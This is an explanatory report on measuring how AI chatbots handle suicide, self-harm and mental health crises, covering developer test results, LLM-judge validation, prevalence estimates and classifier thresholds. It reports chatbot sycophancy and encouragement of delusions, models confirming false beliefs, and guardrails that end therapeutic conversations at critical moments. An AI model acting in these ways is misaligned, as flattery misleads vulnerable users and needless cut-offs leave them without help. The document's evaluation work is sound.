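### Three tests of Claude Opus 4.5

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from three tests of how its Claude models respond to suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
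| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations, continued | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The single messages are synthetic. Some carry a clear risk, such as a request for self-harm methods from a user in crisis, and others are harmless, such as a question about suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of the harmless requests. Anthropic also wrote ambiguous messages, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress, but gives no score for them. These resemble the borderline messages missing from the Verily set, so the 98.6% was measured on the easier messages.

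The multi-turn scenarios test whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. A longer conversation gives it more chances to go wrong. A model with a 98.6% chance of replying well to each of ten messages would get through all ten only 87% of the time if the chances were independent. Errors in one conversation are rarely independent, so this is a rough guide, but scoring whole conversations instead of single replies can by itself lower a score by more than ten percentage points.

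For the third test, Anthropic used real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which had sometimes handled the conversation badly, and the newer model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic explains that the 91% measures how well Opus 4.5 recovers from such a start, not how likely it is to respond well in a new conversation. People who press a feedback button are also not a random sample of users, and most live conversations don't begin with another model's mistakes.

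Anthropic calls this the harder test, but Opus 4.5 did better on it than on the multi-turn scenarios, while the other two models did worse. So no fixed correction can convert a score on one test into a score on the other. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on the single messages but 18 points apart on the real conversations.

The results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, differ even more. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, where lower is better. But when Anthropic asked them to continue older real conversations, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic did not select conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed little correction. It attributes Haiku's higher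 score to training that emphasized pushing back, which could feel excessive to users, a drawback the continuation test does not measure.

### With and without the system prompt

Anthropic ran the 2025 suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation on Claude.ai. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports multi-turn results for suicide and self-harm with and without the prompt. For these multi-turn tests, policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages.

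| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The system prompt makes a bigger difference than the choice of model. The right-hand column applies to people who use Claude.ai. The other column is closer to what people might get from another company's app that runs on Claude without comparable instructions. On single messages that posed a potential risk, Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% even without the prompt, so a test limited to single messages would have shown almost none of this difference.

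The 60% for Fable 5.1 isn't comparable to the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored in 2025, because Anthropic revises its evaluations and notes that older models' results change when it does. It also advises against comparing scores across risk areas, since each has its own grading rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

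These tests are also small. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, a margin of 14 points around 60% implies about 50 independent conversations. Fable 5 had a perfect score on Claude.ai, but with a test of that size, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6% by the rule of three.

### VERA-MH's simulated users and LLM judge

Spring Health's test is called VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health. A language model plays a user with a given persona and talks to the chatbot being tested. An LLM judge then grades the conversation, and the software adds up the grades for each chatbot.

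The judge grades whether the chatbot detects signs of suicide risk, asks about them, guides the user to human help, stays supportive and respects the limits of AI. It rates each of these five behaviors as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

The first version had ten personas, and its judge was unreliable. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) compared the judge with 15 clinicians on 75 rated conversations. The judge gave the same rating as a clinician 60% of the time on how well the chatbot validated the user's feelings, but only 41% on how well the chatbot asked about risk. The judge also tended to be more lenient than the clinicians.

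*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure. The judge now answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The number of personas has grown to 100, with 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. These proportions, which clinicians chose to cover a range of risk, do not reflect how common suicide risk is among chatbot users.

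The developers also had to make the simulated users less polite. Early ones wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers told later ones to end a conversation if it no longer seemed useful, and many did so in apparent frustration.

VERA-MH scores only the text of the chatbot's replies, not pop-ups or referrals to human staff. Anthropic's crisis banner would therefore not count towards the score, however accurate the classifier behind it. Belli and colleagues also say that the rating for detecting risk should not be used on its own to measure detection accuracy.

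### What agreement on simulated chats shows

Bentley, Belli and colleagues published the main clinical validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, in 2026. They simulated 90 conversations using the original ten personas and three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation, and four language models acting as judges rated the same conversations.

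The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the clinicians' majority view and GPT-4o as the judge. For the other three judges, alpha was between 0.77 and 0.82.

The judges were less dependable on the most important rating, "high potential for harm". The clinicians' majority chose it for 106 of the 450 ratings, five for each of 90 conversations. The judges caught between 82 and 90 of these, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%. GPT-4o gave 98 such ratings, close to the clinicians' 106, because its false alarms partly offset its misses. A chatbot's overall score can therefore be about right even when the judge misgrades individual conversations.

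This is good evidence that the judge applies the rules to these simulated conversations much as Spring Health's clinicians do, but weaker evidence that it would do so with real ones. Agreement was higher when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about it than when the risk was lower or the user revealed less. A spectrum effect would produce this pattern, though the groups were small. If real users are more guarded than simulated ones, the judge may agree with clinicians less often on real conversations.

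The simulation didn't control that guardedness well. The developers had told each simulated user how much to disclose, but clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. Belli and colleagues are cautious about these ratings because clinicians may be comparing the chats with therapy sessions, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

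The risk may also have been easy to spot. Clinicians recorded a failure to recognize signs of risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but a failure to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 144. Either the chatbots were very good at noticing risk or the simulated users made it obvious, and it isn't possible to determine which from this study.

All the researchers work for Spring Health and own shares in it. All the clinicians work there too, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have made the clinicians agree more. They also say they don't yet know whether the results carry over to real conversations. They propose testing VERA-MH on real chats, including sets in which suicide risk is less common. The software already allows this, because the judge can grade existing conversations without the simulated user.

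In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. To make the conversations more realistic, it used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Newer models had improved greatly when the crisis was obvious but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. The overall failure rate would therefore depend on how many simulated users were in obvious crisis and how many were writing fiction.

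### From a hard set to live use

A hard set is most useful for comparing two versions of the same system. The comparison is fair if both versions are tested on the same conversations, with the same system prompt and grader, and if the developer did not choose the conversations because one version had failed on them. A large difference then shows that one version handles those conversations better, but not that it handles ordinary chats better. It may have become too cautious in ordinary chats, so the developer needs to test those separately.

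Comparisons between companies rarely meet these conditions. OpenAI's 91% for GPT-5 and Anthropic's 86% for Opus 4.5 both come from tests on suicide and self-harm, but the tests used different conversations and grading rules, so the scores are not evidence that either model was safer.

A test made only of hard cases also can't show how many failures to expect in a million live chats, because it doesn't measure how many of those chats concern suicide or how many of the ones that do are hard. Suppose 1,000 of the chats concern suicide, and the chatbot fails in 9% of those that are as hard as OpenAI's test and in 0.2% of the easier ones. If 5% of the 1,000 are that hard, it will fail in about six chats. If half are that hard, it will fail in about 46. Applying the 9% rate to all 1,000 would give 90 failures, and applying it to the full million would give 90,000.

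## OpenAI's prevalence estimates: what rarity does to precision

A developer has to know how often the target condition occurs in live use to predict how many false alarms a classifier will raise. OpenAI published estimates of these rates for ChatGPT in October 2025, in the same post as its results on hard conversations. The rates are so low that even if a classifier had excellent test results, more than nine in ten of its flags could be wrong.

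### The October 2025 estimates

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. The rows can't be summed to a total, because some users and messages show more than one kind of risk. OpenAI describes the figures as an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods and its users change.

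The estimates are based on what people type, which doesn't always reflect their mental state. The 0.15% excludes a suicidal person who only asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet, and it includes some people whose messages show possible signs of suicide risk but who are in no danger.

Signs of distress appear in a smaller share of messages than of users because people in distress also use ChatGPT for other things. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows those signs. The base rate is therefore much lower for a classifier applied to single messages than for one applied to a user's whole week of messages.

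Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new prevalence estimates. If the earlier estimate of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm, a figure NPR calculated from the October 2025 data.

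OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, where "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones". OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because at that prevalence a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

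### Precision at ChatGPT's rates

The table below applies OpenAI's message rates to an illustrative classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, the values the Verily filter achieved on its own test set.

| Prevalence among messages | Precision | False alarms for each true case flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (suicidal ideation or intent) | 5.8% | 16 |
| 0.03% (emotional attachment) | 3.6% | 27 |
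| 0.01% (psychosis or mania) | 1.2% | 81 |

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a million messages contain 500 true cases. The classifier flags 495 of them. It also flags 0.8% of the other 999,500 messages, which is 7,996 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read 8,491 messages to find the 495 true cases.

The classifier would flag almost as many messages if cases were rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a million messages contain only 100 true cases, but the classifier still flags 8,098 messages. An 80% drop in cases reduces the number of flags by less than 5%, because nearly all the flags were already false alarms.

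Nelson and colleagues projected the Verily filter's precision at prevalences as low as 0.5%. At that prevalence, precision was 38.3% based on the filter's results on their own test set and 3.4% based on its results on the NVIDIA messages. OpenAI's message rates are 10 to 50 times lower than 0.5%. At 0.05%, the highest of those rates, precision would be about 0.35% based on the NVIDIA results, or nearly 290 false alarms for each true case.

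### The specificity needed for a given precision

Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest false-positive rate that a target precision allows:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision

For a precision of 50%, the last fraction equals one. With 99% sensitivity and a prevalence of 0.01%, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.9999, or 0.0099%. The classifier therefore needs a specificity of about 99.99%, which allows one false alarm in roughly 10,000 harmless messages, compared with the 80 that the illustrative classifier raises.

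| Prevalence | Highest false-positive rate for 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.050% | 0.0055% |
| 0.03% | 0.27% | 0.030% | 0.0033% |
| 0.01% | 0.089% | 0.0099% | 0.0011% |

Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision. At a prevalence of 0.01%, raising sensitivity from 99% to 100% increases precision from 1.22% to 1.23%, whereas halving the false-positive rate almost doubles it. A developer can usually lower the false-positive rate by flagging only the clearest messages, but the classifier then misses more cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after a message is flagged.

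### Why small test sets cannot establish it

A test set the size of Verily's is too small to show that a classifier is this specific. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on 900 non-crisis messages, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3/900, or 0.33%, by the rule of three. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a sensitivity of 99%, its precision could then be as low as 2.9%, meaning that about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

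Projections from so few messages are also unstable. OpenAI's moderation model raised a single false alarm on Verily's test set. At a prevalence of 0.01%, its results there project to a precision of 3.6%. The projection would have been 100% with no false alarms and 1.9% with two, so it can depend heavily on how the clinicians judged a single message.

To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.0099%, a developer would need a test with about 30,000 non-cases and no false alarms. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 0.005%, about half the permitted level, would still have only about a one in five chance of passing. A larger test could allow a few false alarms but would need more labels.

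A company with live traffic can label fewer messages. It can run the classifier on a million random messages and count the flags. Since almost all of the messages are non-cases, 300 flags would mean that the false-positive rate is no higher than about 0.03%, even if every flag were wrong. Reviewers could then read only those 300 messages to find the precision. Outside researchers can rarely do this because they don't have the messages.

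### From the flagged share back to prevalence

OpenAI's estimates themselves depend on a detection system that makes mistakes, so the share of messages or users it flags is not the same as the share of true cases. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

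true prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a system flags 0.15% of users. The true prevalence depends heavily on error rates that would look negligible in most tests.

| False-positive rate | True prevalence if sensitivity is 90% | True prevalence if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167% | 0.300% |
| 0.05% | 0.111% | 0.200% |
| 0.1% | 0.056% | 0.100% |
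| 0.15% | 0 | 0 |

If the system had 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms, and about 500,000 of the 900 million weekly users would be true cases, instead of 1.35 million. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the true cases, there would be 2.7 million. The false-positive rate cannot be above 0.15%, because the prevalence would then be negative.

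OpenAI gives no sensitivity or false-positive rate for its detection system in the October post, so readers cannot apply the correction to its figures. It also doesn't say whether it had already adjusted them, for example by having people check a sample of flags. Error rates are also missing for ChatGPT's alerts to parents of teenage users. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, says it does not know how often the system fails to send an alert.

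If OpenAI's figure of 0.01% is simply the share of messages that its system flagged for psychosis or mania, the system's false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.01%, because the flagged messages include any false alarms. Its specificity would then be at least 99.99%, far higher than any test of 900 messages could demonstrate. Otherwise, OpenAI reached the figure by some further step, such as a second check of the flagged messages. A system with the Verily filter's false-positive rate of 0.8% would have flagged about 80 times as many messages.

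Even a company that roughly knows its error rates may learn little from correcting for them. Suppose it tests the system on 10,000 non-cases and finds ten false alarms. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the system flags 0.15% of users and has 90% sensitivity, the true prevalence could be anything from zero to about 0.11%.

Reviewing a random sample of flagged users gives a better estimate for less work, because true prevalence also equals flagged share × precision / sensitivity. If reviewers read the conversations of 300 flagged users and judge 100 to be true cases, precision is 33%, give or take about five percentage points. The estimated prevalence is 0.15% × 0.333 / 0.90, or about 0.056%. This method doesn't require the false-positive rate, but it does require the sensitivity, which is harder to measure because the missed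 cases are scattered among the unflagged users.

Changes in the detection system can also look like changes in users' behavior. In the example with a true prevalence of 0.056%, suppose the company halves the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. The flagged share falls from 0.15% to 0.10%, so measured distress drops by a third even though users' behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that, for this kind of reason, its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

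The correction removes only what counts as an error under the definition of the target condition. Anthropic's crisis classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so the share it flags would overstate the share of users at risk even if it made no errors under that definition.

### Later estimates from Claude.ai

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions have since published estimates for Claude in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They analyzed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe "reality distortion potential", which includes a chatbot confirming delusional beliefs or supplying fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations. In its summary of the study, Anthropic put severe user vulnerability at about one in 300 conversations,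 severe attachment to the chatbot at one in 1,200 and severe reliance or dependency at one in 2,500.

These figures cannot confirm or contradict OpenAI's because the unit is a conversation rather than a message or a user, and the definitions differ. Severe vulnerability includes people facing abuse, homelessness or financial collapse as well as those who are suicidal. The rate also depends on the severity cut-off. Another one in 55 conversations showed moderate vulnerability, so counting both levels would raise the rate from 0.3% to about 2.1%.

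The method shows how screening can help with rarity. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those Opus read, so screening had made severe cases nearly 14 times as common. If Opus had wrongly rated as severe 0.5% of the non-severe conversations left after screening, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. The same error rate across all 1.5 million conversations would have produced about 7,500 false alarms.

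Screening discards some true cases. In a check on 5,000 conversations that users submitted as feedback, the screener excluded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. Sharma and colleagues suggest that screening may also have reduced false positives, but they did not formally evaluate this.

The full classifiers were tested on 50 conversations, with extra examples that an earlier classifier had rated severe. Opus matched the human labeler's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement on a four-level scale, but 50 conversations are far too few to establish a false-positive rate below 0.5%. Even with no wrong "severe" ratings, the upper bound on that rate would have been 6%.

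The published confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty. For "actualized" reality distortion, where users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, the estimate was 0.048% of conversations, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample was huge, and it accounts for sampling error but not for the model's classification errors.

Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of confirmed examples for checking that classifier. They argue that they still have reasonable assurance of a low false-positive rate, because a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections when they scanned a larger dataset. A low flagged share does limit how high the false-positive rate can be. But with a flagged share of 0.048%, the false-positive rate could still be 0.03%, in which case more than half of the detections would be false.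 The researchers advise against treating their results as high-precision estimates, and the figures are better read as rough orders of magnitude.

### Why precision does not transfer between services

Prevalence can vary widely within one service. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of Claude.ai conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The same classifier could therefore have very different precision on a coding assistant and a companion app, even if both ran on the same model.

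Prevalence is likely to differ more between types of service. People use a general assistant for homework, recipes and code, and few of their messages concern mental health. A therapy app attracts people who already want help with their feelings. Most people who contact a crisis line do so because they or someone they know is in trouble. The table shows how these differences could affect precision, using invented prevalences and a sensitivity of 99% throughout.

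| Service | Assumed prevalence | Precision if the false-positive rate is 0.8% everywhere | Assumed false-positive rate on the service's own messages | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.05% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Therapy app | 2% | 72% | 5% | 29% |
| Crisis line | 30% | 98% | 15% | 74% |

If the false-positive rate is the same for every service, precision rises steeply from the general assistant to the crisis line. But a therapy app receives more borderline messages, such as messages about grief or past ideation, so its false-positive rate is likely to be higher. With the rates in the fourth column, the therapy app has lower precision than the general assistant, even though cases are 40 times as common on the app. Correcting for prevalence alone would therefore rank the two services in the wrong order.

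The most useful target condition may change as well. On a crisis line, a classifier that detects any sign of suicidal thinking would flag a large share of conversations, which would not help staff decide whom to answer first. They would need one that detects immediate danger, and both the prevalence of that condition and the classifier's error rates would be different.

A method for auditing a classifier can also work at one base rate and fail at a lower one. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a therapy app, applied the rule of three to a random sample of 600 conversations to set an upper limit on the share in which the app's safeguards had missed a risk. With no misses found, a sample of that size gives a limit of 0.5%. That limit would be informative on a service where several percent of conversations involve suicidal thoughts. On ChatGPT, it would be ten times the estimated share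 of messages with suicidal signs. A random sample of 600 ChatGPT messages would contain no such message about three times in four, so a classifier that never flagged anything would usually pass.

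## Choosing a threshold when most alerts will be false

In 2026, researchers measured the trade-off between missed crises and false alarms on 200 conversation segments from a deployed mental health chatbot. Five clinicians independently labeled every segment. The researchers ran one language model with five prompts, each more sensitive than the last. The share of crises missed fell from 87% to 0%, while the false-positive rate rose.

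One of the more sensitive prompts caught 98.9% of the crises, so at least 87 of the 200 segments must have been crises, because a single miss among fewer cases would have produced a lower percentage. Crises therefore made up at least 43% of the sample, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. If the sample contained about 90 crises, the true miss rate of the prompt with the perfect score could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

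Most of the model's errors were on segments where the clinicians disagreed. No prompt can settle these cases, so the developer has to decide which kind of error to prefer.

### The decision rule

Suppose a message has probability p of being a true case. Flagging it brings a benefit B if it is one and a cost C if it isn't, both compared with leaving it alone. On average, a flag does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

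flag if p > C / (C + B)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, set out this rule for medical predictions. If B is 200 times C, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The table applies the rule to four responses. The ratio for human review comes from the survey of telehealth company staff described below, and the other three are invented.

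| Response to a flag | Benefit of a true alert divided by cost of a false one | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 | 0.5% |
| Review by trained staff | 20 | 4.8% |
| Contact with a relative | 4 | 20% |
| Contact with emergency services | 1 | 50% |

Emergency services have the lowest ratio, even though they can save a life, because B is only the benefit a response adds over the alternatives. If a reviewer could have kept the user safe by phone, sending the police adds little benefit and could do a good deal of harm.

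The threshold applies to each message, whereas precision is an average over all flagged messages. Suppose 1,000 flagged messages consist of 60 near-certain crises and 940 messages that are almost certainly harmless. Precision is 6%, which exceeds the 4.8% threshold for human review, but reviewers should read only the 60.

The rule also needs a reliable probability, and a language model that answers only "crisis" or "no crisis" doesn't provide one. Its threshold is implicit and can vary by model. When three language models judged the same 3,000 items in *aipsy-judge* (2026), Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%.

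A developer can still apply the rule by looking at the extra flags that a more sensitive prompt produces. If the prompt adds 1,000 flags and clinicians find ten crises among them, the extra flags have a precision of 1%. Under the ratios above, that is high enough to justify showing a banner but too low to justify using a reviewer's time.

### From banners to emergency calls

At a prevalence of 0.05%, the illustrative classifier from the previous section has a precision of 5.8%, more than ten times the precision threshold for showing a banner. The Verily filter's results on NVIDIA's messages project to a precision of about 0.35% at the same prevalence, which is below the threshold, so banners shown on its flags would on average do slightly more harm than good.

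The rule also shows when a banner appears too rarely. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts, and the crisis banner appeared in only four. In one case, the patient reported having thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results, and in none of 16 when it included normal results. This patient's risk is far above a 0.5% threshold with or without normal test results.

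A banner does little harm only if the conversation can continue. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, cites a study in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. If a flag ends the conversation, C is larger and the threshold should be higher.

Human review takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy. With a threshold of 4.8%, the 5.8% precision for suicidal messages is just high enough on average to justify review, but the 1.2% precision for psychosis or mania is too low.

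The relevant probability for contacting relatives or emergency services is the probability that an alert is correct after a person has reviewed the case, because the classifier's own flags are too often wrong. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide prediction from health records, reaches the same conclusion about coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds, but suggests that imprecise models could help guide low-risk interventions. It also warns that harm from police wellness checks may differ between groups of patients.

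Raising the classifier's threshold until its flags justify the more serious steps would leave many people without help. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, found that algorithms with specificities above 90% generally had sensitivities below 50%. Using a low threshold for the banner and higher thresholds for the more serious steps avoids a single compromise.

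### Does low precision matter?

Precision still matters, even if a banner is justified at a precision of 1%. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* rejects the claim that low precision makes a suicide prediction model useless and argues for judging models by net benefit. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* defines net benefit as the share of people who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. The weight is t / (1 − t), which equals C / B, where t is the threshold.

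At 0.05% prevalence, the illustrative classifier raises 495 true alerts and 7,996 false alarms per million messages. For a banner, where the benefit of a true alert (B) is 200 times the harm of a false alarm (C), the false alarms cancel out the benefit of 40 true alerts, leaving a net benefit equivalent to 455 true alerts. The net benefit falls to 95 for human review, where B is 20 times C, and to −1,504 for direct contact with relatives, where B is 4 times C.

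Economic studies of suicide prediction support low thresholds for cheap interventions. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an analysis of American primary care in which safety planning and telephone calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide. Cognitive behavioral therapy, which costs more, required 1.7%. These figures don't transfer directly to chatbot classifiers, because suicide attempts are more serious than most of the messages those classifiers look for.

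The calculation assumes that each false alert adds the same burden however many there are, which fails when reviewers run out of time. Suppose a team can read 1,000 flags a day, and the current threshold produces that many, including 60 crises. A lower threshold produces 3,000 flags, including 75 crises. If the team reads a random 1,000 of them, it will find only about 25 crises. Reading the highest-scoring messages first would avoid much of the loss if higher scores reliably indicate a greater chance of crisis.

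Some health systems already choose thresholds partly by staff capacity, as described in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work also depends on how staff handle repeated alerts for the same patient and how many alerts concern risks they already know about. The developers of the therapy chatbot Ash tightened their threshold for human review.

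Users may also learn to ignore banners. Someone who sees a helpline number whenever they mention a sad song may not notice it when they need it. Anthropic's two-hour gap between banners limits the repetition but doesn't prevent false alarms. A company could measure whether users learn to ignore banners by comparing how often they open the helpline link on their first banner and on later ones.

The harm would be more serious if people stopped telling chatbots about suicidal thoughts. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis. Some did so because they feared burdening others. They would have reason to say less to a chatbot that might alert their family.

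Participants in a study of Sona, a mental health chatbot, knew that certain answers could lead to a call from a clinician. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) warn that some participants may have underreported suicidal thoughts or avoided the calls. However, several of the seven alerted participants they interviewed found the contact reassuring. The evidence for this concern is indirect, and a classifier's accuracy figures would not reveal underreporting, because a crisis that nobody writes about is not counted in the two-by-two table.

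### Two-stage detection

A second classifier can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose the first classifier has sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.95. The second, with sensitivity 0.92 and specificity 0.98, checks every message the first one flags, and the system raises an alert only if both flag it.

In a million messages at a prevalence of 0.05%, the two stages would produce these results if their errors were independent:

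| | True cases | Non-cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 500 | 999,500 | – |
| Flagged by the first stage | 490 | 49,975 | 1.0% |
| Flagged by both stages | 451 | 1,000 | 31% |

The combined sensitivity is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 0.90. The combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, for a specificity of 0.999. Reviewers would read about 1,450 messages instead of more than 50,000, but the system would miss 49 crises instead of ten. The second stage cannot recover a crisis that the first stage missed, so the first stage should have the lower threshold.

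This arrangement is also cheaper, since the slower and more expensive model reads only about 5% of the messages.

### When both stages make the same mistake

The 31% precision depends on the second stage wrongly flagging only 2% of the non-cases it receives. But the first stage has already wrongly flagged all of those non-cases, and many will be messages about grief, fiction or past suicidal thoughts. The Verily filter's false-positive rate was 0.8% on routine health messages and 14% on NVIDIA's. If the second stage also had a 14% false-positive rate, it would let through about 7,000 false alarms, and precision would fall to 6%.

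Two language models are likely to share errors because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models pick the better of two replies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Google models. Errors were much less correlated between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one, so a pair of dissimilar models may work better than two of the best.

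*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a related arrangement, in which a cheap classifier passes the cases it is unsure about to a language model. Even with the best possible thresholds, these pairs were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. When the cheap classifier Jev was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

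Both studies used general grading tasks, but models make similar errors on conversations about crises. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentioned cuts without saying what caused them. Clinicians marked this as an early warning, but five of six models labeled it as confirmed self-harm. Another user announced being 100 days clean, which clinicians read as a sign of a past crisis, but all six models missed it. Byun and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common shared mistakes are.

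A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the second stage on messages that the first stage flagged. Clinicians might label 1,000 of them. At a precision of 1%, about 990 would be non-cases, enough for a useful estimate of the second stage's false-positive rate. The ten or so crises would be too few to estimate its sensitivity, so the developer would need to find more crises.

### Crisis Message Detector-1

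*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector-1, a two-stage system that the American telehealth company Cerebral used before large language models were common in this work. It screened patients' messages to their care teams for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-harm. The first stage selected messages that contained any of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". The second stage, a simple statistical classifier called a logistic regression model, flagged some of these for crisis specialists, who read every one.

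To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis. After discussion they settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, if the model's probabilities are accurate.

| | Retrospective test | Live test, messages past the word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 9,795 |
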